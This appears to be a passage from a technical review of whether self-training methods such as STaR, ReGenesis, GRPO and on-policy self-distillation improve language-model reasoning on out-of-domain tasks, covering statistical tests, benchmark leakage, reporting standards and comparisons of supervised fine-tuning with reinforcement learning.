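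Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with and without the bugs. Fixing both bugs raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 48.3% to 54.0%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test outside the training domain, from 43.8% to 49.8%. A software bug could therefore look like poor transfer. There is no sign that these bugs affected the ReGenesis study. Peng and colleagues used the same training settings for all their Mistral models in that study, so a bug would probably have affected every method.

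### How much could be chance

AQUA has 254 test questions. After STaR training on GSM8K, Mistral's score on it rose from 41.3% to 46.9%, or from 105 correct answers to 119. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With p₁ = 0.413, p₂ = 0.469 and n = 254, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points. The 5.6-point gain is about 1.3 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

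The scores aren't really independent, however, because both models answered the same questions. A *paired test* uses this. It ignores every question that both models got right or both got wrong, and compares the number that became right after training (b) with the number that became wrong (c). If training made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely. The result in standard errors is roughly

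(b − c) / √(b + c)

A net gain of 14 questions could mean that 20 became right and 6 became wrong, which is a gain of 2.7 standard errors and would arise by chance about 1% of the time. If 64 became right and 50 became wrong, the same gain would be only 1.3 standard errors and would arise by chance about 22% of the time. Peng and colleagues report only total scores, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

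When Yang and Hou raised the limit on response length for the DeepSeek models, all five MATH responses that had hit the old limit reached an answer, and no others ran out of space. This is weak evidence because so few responses changed. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about 6% of the time.

A paired test compares two particular models. To find out whether the *method* works, researchers also need to repeat the training with different random seeds, because each seed (the number that sets the order of the data and other random choices) produces a different model. ReGenesis used several seeds only in its experiment on mixing datasets.

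Testing the same model repeatedly matters most with small benchmarks. *A Sober Look* tested nine models 20 times each. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 questions, scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs for tests of this size. Changing the hardware moved one model's AIME score by as much as 8 points.

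Repeating the starting model's test is especially important because one score is the baseline for many comparisons. In the ReGenesis study, the starting score of 38.4% on ANLI is the baseline for 20 trained models. If that score were 3.7 points too low, the size of the GSM8K discrepancy, STaR's average gain on ANLI would fall from 4.4 points to 0.7, and its average over all 30 train-test pairs would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Because the 30 results share baselines, they are much weaker evidence than 30 separate experiments.

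These uncertainties affect some findings more than others. STaR's average change of +0.8 points is too close to zero to call a gain or a loss. ReGenesis raised 28 of the 30 results, and its average change over all 30 is +5.7 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over STaR doesn't depend on the starting scores. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain STaR's 13.4-point fall on BIG-Bench Hard, because that benchmark has more than 6,000 questions. The fall must come from the scoring, the particular training run or a real change in the model.

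### How far a new task is from the old one

STaR gained 8.6 points on OpenBookQA after training on ARC-Challenge. This counts as out-of-domain transfer, although both datasets consist of four-option, school-level science questions. One ARC-style example in the study's prompts is about which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands, and an OpenBookQA question is about what has more gravity than Earth but less than the Sun.

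Some of the gain on OpenBookQA seems to come from its similarity to ARC-Challenge. After training on ARC-Challenge answers without any reasoning, Mistral gained 2.8 points on OpenBookQA but got worse on the other five tests, by 19.5 points on ASDIV and 23.2 on BIG-Bench Hard. Practice with the subject and question format therefore helped even without rationales. STaR gained more, so its rationales may have added something, but going from ARC-Challenge to OpenBookQA is an easy test of whether reasoning carries over.

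A new task can differ from the training tasks in its format, in the reasoning it requires, or in both. *SATQuest* (2025) presents the same logic problems in mathematical notation, as stories, and in DIMACS, a plain format meant for computer programs. A model that had learned to solve the mathematical version improved very little on the other two, and on the DIMACS version it tended to write long, faulty reasoning. If a change of format alone can block transfer, a model's failure on a different subject in a different format doesn't show which difference was responsible.

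Fine-tuning may be particularly sensitive to the format of the question. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. Reinforcement learning on one type of question often helped with other types, but after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, performance collapsed on the types left out of training.

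The study also adjusts the model's score by subtracting that of a dummy predictor, which always gives the most common answer. Without this correction, a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases could score 95% by always predicting no change. The same correction would help in transfer tests with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, where a model can gain just by shifting towards the most common answer.

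### Test questions the model has already seen

The text a model was trained on before self-training may include test questions from an out-of-domain dataset, sometimes with their answers. This is called *benchmark leakage*. The six out-of-domain datasets in the ReGenesis study were all public before Mistral-7B and Llama-3 were trained, so either model's training data could have included some of the questions.

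Leakage can make transfer look either worse or better than it is. If the starting model remembers an answer, fine-tuning might disturb that memory, and the lost point would look like worse reasoning. Fine-tuning might also make a half-remembered answer easier to produce, which would look like a gain. In either case, the test partly measures memory, so it is a less reliable measure of transfer, however different it is from the training data.

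One check is to test models on questions written after the starting model's training ended, as *A Sober Look* does with AIME 2025. LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, beat the base model by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but scored 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025. Oat-Zero, another version, gained 7.3 points on the first test and 0.1 on the second. The 2025 problems were harder for all these models, which leaves less room for a difference to show, and each score has a standard deviation of about 3 points. *A Sober Look* attributes the pattern to overfitting to the older test. Leakage of the 2024 problems into the pretraining data could also contribute, if reinforcement learning made remembered answers easier to recall.

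### The minimum report for a transfer claim

A study that says self-training helps or harms reasoning on new tasks should report at least the following:

1. **Matched baselines.** Scores for the starting and trained models with the same prompts, both with and without worked examples, and with one answer per question as well as any vote.
2. **Readable answers.** The share of each model's responses that contain no usable answer or run out of space, and accuracy under both a strict and a lenient scoring rule. For GSM8K, the rules in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) try four answer formats in turn and leave fewer than 0.1% of responses unread.
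3. **Paired results.** The number of questions that became right and the number that became wrong on each test, with the individual responses available for others to rescore.
4. **Repeated runs.** At least three training runs, with the spread between them, and repeated tests of the starting model.
5. **Separate kinds of distance.** One test with familiar reasoning in a new format and one with new reasoning in a familiar format, including some questions written after the starting model's training ended.
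6. **Results for each benchmark.** In-domain scores, every out-of-domain score, and the average with any extreme result left out.
7. **A control.** Another copy of the model with the same amount of training but without the feature that is supposed to help. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) includes a version that received rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct, and this version did not reproduce the gains on other tasks. For STaR, a suitable control would train on the same number of rationales without the answer filter.

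Most of this requires only saved responses and some additional testing. The repeated training runs and the control take more compute, but for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a few thousand short rationales, a laboratory that can run the original experiment can easily do them too.

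## Is the cause in the rationales or in the training step

In the ReGenesis study, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on STaR's and ReGenesis's rationales with the same training settings, so ReGenesis's lead of about 5 points in transfer probably comes from the rationales. The two sets of rationales differ in many ways, though, and the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. It also doesn't rule out the training step as a cause, since another kind of training might have produced better transfer from STaR's rationales.

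### Two rationales for the same question

The paper's appendix gives rationales from each method for the same five GSM8K questions. In one, Tim cycles 20 miles each way to work five days a week and takes a 200-mile ride at the weekend, all at 25 miles per hour. The task is to find how many hours he rides each week.

STaR's rationale is five plain sentences. In it, Tim rides 40 miles a day, which makes 200 for the working week, and the weekend ride brings the total to 400 miles, or 16 hours. ReGenesis's rationale is about twice as long and contains a statement that it will follow steps, then five numbered steps, most of them with headings.

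It also contains the false claim that Tim has no separate weekend ride, and therefore reuses the commuting distance for the weekend. Both distances happen to be 200 miles, so the answer is still 16 hours and the filter accepts it. In this example, the method with better transfer produced the worse reasoning.

| Feature | STaR | ReGenesis |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies, by Mistral's own grouping | Five groups | Ten groups |
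| Layout | A few terse sentences | Numbered steps |
| Length for Tim's question | About 80 words and symbols | About 160 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Three for GSM8K | None |
| Last instruction before writing | None; the model continues the examples | Solve the task step by step, using the outline |
| Usual ending | Hash marks and the answer | An ordinary sentence |
| Questions the model failed | Correct answer in view while writing | Correct answer in view only while planning |

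Some of the wording in STaR's training data came from its solved examples, not from the model. One of the three examples is about Betty, who is saving for a $100 wallet, and the same problem is among the five questions in the appendix. Mistral's rationale for it opens with the same sentence as the solved example, word for word.

ReGenesis's rationales may be closer to what Mistral would write on its own. The prompt that produces them asks for a step-by-step solution, and so does the test prompt. Mistral also seems to number its steps by default, because one rationale that LMSI discarded has numbered steps even though none of LMSI's GSM8K examples do. The direct check would be to compare how probable each set of rationales was under the starting model, but Peng and colleagues don't report this.

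### The missing control

A simple experiment would separate several of these features. The researchers would ask Mistral to think step by step, with no solved examples, guidelines or outlines, keep up to five correct rationales per question, and fine-tune on them with the usual settings. Peng and colleagues didn't include such a run. Its average transfer over the 30 train-test pairs would be informative whatever it turned out to be:

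| Transfer of the control | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Near +5.7, like ReGenesis | The solved examples hold STaR back, and the guidelines and outlines add little |
| Near +0.8, like STaR | The solved examples do little harm, and the guidelines and outlines help |
| In between | Both matter |
| Clearly negative | Fine-tuning on filtered text does harm by itself, and both methods partly make up for it |

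The control would also be simpler to analyse. Let π(r | x) be the probability that the model writes rationale r for question x. If the model samples rationales from the question alone and then trains on all of them, the average direction of the first training step is

Σ π(r | x) ∇ log π(r | x) = ∇ Σ π(r | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

When a model trains on its own unfiltered rationales, the updates from different rationales cancel out on average, because the rationales' probabilities always add up to one. If an answer filter keeps a share c of the attempts at a question, the average update follows ∇ log c, which raises the chance of a correct answer to that question. The filter is the only source of this average change, though the change can still have side effects on other tasks because every task uses the same parameters.

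In STaR, the model writes its rationales with solved examples in the prompt and then trains on them without those examples. Even if the filter kept every attempt, training would still move the model towards the way it writes after reading the examples. ReGenesis has the same effect because it leaves out its outlines during training. Each method therefore teaches the model both to prefer correct attempts and to write as if the missing examples or outlines were in the prompt.

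The cancellation is exact only for the first step, and only when sampling at a temperature of 1. Peng and colleagues sampled ReGenesis's rationales at 0.85.

### The same training with different texts

Studies by Singh and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues found that training on solutions from the model itself or a related model worked better than training on human-written ones. These results don't isolate the effect of wording, because the solutions could also differ in quality. Only Ren and colleagues tested on a different kind of task, and their comparison left out the model's own solutions.

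There is a theoretical reason to expect a model's own text to disturb it less. One measure of how far training moves a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. If a model answers a question correctly with probability c, and training leaves it writing only its correct attempts in their old proportions, the divergence from the starting model is

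log₂(1/c)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability c, and training makes it reproduce exactly the distribution of its own correct responses. No other model that always answers correctly is closer to the starting model in KL divergence. At c = 0.5, the divergence is 1 bit. If training instead teaches the model to write only texts from a set that it had a one-in-a-million chance of producing, the divergence is at least about 20 bits. But these figures measure change on the training questions, and a large change there need not hurt other tasks.

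In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the missing control. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 of its own correct mathematics responses. In one version, the model was given only the questions when it generated the responses, and in the other it was also given a full correct solution.

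| Training text | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written from the question alone | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with a solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Training on responses written from the question alone lowered the average score by about 1 point, while training on the other responses lowered it by about 30. Both runs used the same model, fine-tuning method and number of responses, and every response ended in a correct answer. So for this model, fine-tuning on filtered text did little harm by itself, and the large drop came from the kind of text used.

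The first version of the data matches what one round of STaR would produce without solved examples or rationalization. The second resembles rationalization, except that STaR shows the model only the correct answer, not a whole solution. All four tests are mathematical, so the result doesn't cover transfer to other kinds of task. The starting model was also already strong and had little to gain from its own solutions.

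Kim and colleagues think the damage comes from the model expressing less doubt. They took 100 problems that the model solved in 12.5% to 50% of attempts, varied what information it could see, and counted how often it used ten words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

| In view besides the question | Correct (%) | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
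| The final write-up of a solution | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with a solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution, including its reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that can see the solution while it writes its reasoning has no need to doubt its approach or backtrack. If it trains on that reasoning and then faces a new problem without help, it may commit to a wrong approach and never check it. Asking the model to include more uncertainty while it could see the solution raised the count only to 31.4, and training guided by that prompt still caused large performance losses.

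To test whether the ten missing words were a cause, the researchers penalized them during reinforcement learning, even in correct solutions. Scores fell, though less than they had under training with the solution in view. Because the penalty also shortened the responses, part of the fall could come from the model doing less work on each problem. The explanation also applies poorly to the 2022 and 2024 experiments. STaR's rationales were a few sentences long and the solved examples expressed no doubt, so the training probably had few such habits to remove.

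### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of wanted outputs, as STaR does, is called *supervised fine-tuning*. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new attempts as it changes. In the common method GRPO, it makes several attempts at a question, and each attempt receives the weight

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. STaR would give them weights of 1 and 0, so it never pushes the model away from a wrong attempt. If all eight are correct, GRPO gives them all zero and the question has no effect, while STaR goes on training on questions that the model has already mastered.

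Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and ran a text version and an image version of each task.

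| Task under the new rule | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model kept giving compass directions, which would be wrong under the new rule even if the route was right. That is a failure to follow the prompt, but it isn't evidence that the model had lost the ability to navigate.

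The comparison also changed more than the training rule, because under reinforcement learning the model received feedback from a checker on each attempt and could revise its answer. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more revisions was important for generalization. They also had to start reinforcement learning from a model that had already gone through some supervised fine-tuning, which gave its answers a stable format. So their results don't show that supervised fine-tuning should be avoided altogether.

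Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks more often in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained with supervised fine-tuning. They then used each method to train Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. For supervised fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, with its long reasoning mode either on or off, and the researchers kept the correct ones. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores, because the paper prints one average as 60.0 when it should be 51.0.

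| Tests (four in each group) | Before (%) | Supervised, long reasoning (%) | Supervised, short reasoning (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

Most of the supervised models' gain on other reasoning comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored 10.7%. When ACPBench is excluded, the model trained on long reasoning gained about 1 point, and the one trained with reinforcement learning gained about 10.

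The non-reasoning tests include conversation, following instructions and spotting made-up facts. Supervised training on long reasoning cut the score on HaluEval, which tests for made-up facts, from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing yes or no at random would score about 50%, so most of the answers were probably in a format the scorer couldn't read.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each kind of training changes the model internally, but their measurements only partly support this. On non-reasoning inputs, the internal shift was 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after supervised training on long reasoning, although the scores differed by 32 points. Supervised training on short reasoning caused a shift of 113.7 but did less damage than supervised training on long reasoning.

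This is only an analogy for STaR, because the experiment changed the text as well as the training step. A different model wrote the supervised solutions, while reinforcement learning used the trained model's own attempts. Training a model to imitate another can require a much larger change, measured by KL divergence, than training it to prefer its own correct attempts. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) also argues that a model forgets less when reinforcement learning uses its current attempts. If this is because the attempts are the model's own, STaR should share some of the advantage, since its first round also uses the model's own text.

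Others have questioned how general the contrast is. The early dip that Ren and colleagues found can make a short run of supervised training look worse than it is, and Limozin and colleagues traced some poor supervised results to software bugs. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that take images as input, attributes much of the gap to the training data and proposes closing it by filtering that data.

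### Learning from a better-informed copy

On-policy self-distillation, a family of methods from 2026, uses two copies of a model. The student sees only the question and writes an attempt. The teacher doesn't write one, but it also sees extra information, such as a correct solution. At each token of the student's attempt, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Like STaR, this teaches a model to write as if it had seen something that will be missing later. The methods are only analogous, because self-distillation doesn't keep or discard whole attempts, and the student learns from its failed attempts too.

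Kim and colleagues compared SDPO, a widely used form of self-distillation, with GRPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems. GRPO raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC 2023. SDPO with full solutions lowered the scores by roughly 40% and 15%. Its learning rate was ten times GRPO's, which could have made it look worse, but lowering the rate only delayed the decline. Updating the teacher along with the student made the losses larger, because a more confident student became a still more confident teacher. STaR could have a similar feedback loop, because each round's model generates the next round's data.

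SDPO did well in earlier work on chemistry questions, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it suits narrow sets of similar problems. TechTalks' *The paradox of LLM self-distillation* tells developers that they can comfortably use it in such domains, and describes severe losses on unseen tests after training on larger problem sets. But in Kim and colleagues' paper, the losses on unseen tests were larger with smaller training sets, even though training on a few problems quickly raised the score on those problems.

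Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, blame two features of SDPO. The teacher sees a complete solution, so the student learns to imitate that solution's approach and wording. Training also covers the whole response, including the correct part before the first mistake. In 50 sampled questions from each of three sciences, the pressure to change was stronger on that correct part than on the sentence with the mistake (0.98 against 0.89 per token in biology).

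In the ROSD method, the model compares a failed attempt with a successful one, quotes the sentence where the failure begins, and writes a short explanation of how to fix it. The teacher sees that explanation instead of the whole solution, and training starts at the quoted sentence. Removing the explanation lowered average in-domain accuracy by 2.4 to 5.3 points across three models, and training on the whole response lowered it by 1.1 to 3.1. So both what the teacher sees and which part of the response is trained on seem to matter, at least in-domain.

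The researchers also trained models on one of five subjects (biology, chemistry, physics, materials science and tool use) and tested them on the other four. The paper doesn't subtract the starting scores, so the percentage-point changes below are calculated from its results.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, in-domain | Qwen3-4B, transfer | Qwen3-8B, in-domain | Qwen3-8B, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +18.5 | −1.9 | +21.9 | +1.6 |
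| SDPO | +15.7 | −20.0 | +22.4 | −16.4 |
| ROSD | +21.5 | −5.9 | +23.3 | −1.0 |

All three methods train on the model's own attempts at the same questions and raise in-domain scores by a similar amount, but their transfer differs by up to 18 points. Training on a model's own text is therefore not enough to protect its other abilities, and the training signal matters a good deal.

Some of SDPO's loss comes from answers in the wrong format. After training on tool use, the smaller model scored about 1% on four-option science questions, where guessing would get 25%, so it had probably stopped giving answers in the required form. The larger model had similar trouble with tool use after training on three of the sciences. Without those seven results, SDPO's transfer is still −12.9 and −9.4 points. ROSD's advantage over SDPO may also come partly from its fixed teacher. SDPO's teacher changed during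 training in these experiments, which Kim and colleagues found harmful.

Training a model only on answers, and not on the reasoning text, can still affect its performance on other tasks. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, cut a model's reasoning short at a random point and trained it only to give the answer it would have given after the full reasoning. After training on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B gained 13.4 points on MATH-500 when limited to 512 reasoning tokens, but lost 5.2 when allowed 8,192. With the larger limit, it gained 5.1 points on one other mathematics test and lost 2.0 on another. The method is very different from STaR, but these results show that measured transfer can depend on how many tokens the model is allowed in the test.

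*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to changing only the training step. It uses Qwen3-4B, which can answer with a long reasoning mode on or off. With the mode on, the model solved graph-colouring problems, in which the points of a network must be coloured so that no two connected points match. The researchers kept the correct solutions, as STaR does, and used them to train the same model with the mode off. The amount of reasoning hidden from this student ranged from none to all of it, starting from the beginning. One set of models learned by supervised fine-tuning on the rest of each solution. Another set learned by self-distillation on the student's own attempts, with a teacher given only the question and the hidden part of the reasoning. On GSM8K, which was not used in this training, the model scored about 86% beforehand.

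| Reasoning hidden from the student | Graph colouring, supervised (%) | Graph colouring, self-distillation (%) | GSM8K, supervised (%) | GSM8K, self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 92.3 | 84.8 | 92.6 |
| 30% | 94.1 | 95.8 | 82.2 | 89.6 |
| 50% | 95.1 | 97.0 | 77.0 | 90.8 |
| 70% | 94.2 | 97.5 | 68.5 | 87.7 |
| All | 88.7 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 87.0 |

The supervised model in the top row trained on its own complete, correct reasoning, so it is the closest to STaR. It improved from 29% to 95.4% on graph colouring but lost about 1 point on GSM8K, much like the near-zero transfer of STaR in the ReGenesis study. The self-distilled model in that row gained about 7 points on GSM8K, but it didn't learn from the kept solutions. With nothing hidden, its teacher was given only the question, and the only difference between teacher and student at the start was that the teacher had the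 long reasoning mode on. The gap of about 8 points between the two models therefore can't be attributed to the training step alone.

Further down the table, the supervised models' training step stays the same, but they train on worse text, in which the solutions are missing their openings. Their GSM8K scores fell further as the text got worse, while their graph colouring scores stayed high. Supervised fine-tuning seems to make transfer depend heavily on the quality of the text. The self-distilled models never fell below their starting score on GSM8K, but they trained on their own fresh attempts and never on the shortened solutions, so the two methods differ in both text and training step in every row.

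Kalwar and colleagues conclude that masked self-distillation doesn't cause catastrophic forgetting (a severe loss of earlier abilities). In the reverse test, Qwen3-8B was trained on GSM8K and tested on graph colouring, and whether the result supports that conclusion depends on the baseline. The best version scored 87%, compared with 33% for the starting model with its long reasoning mode off and 95.5% with the mode on. Testing the trained model with that mode switched back on would show whether it had lost any of the ability.
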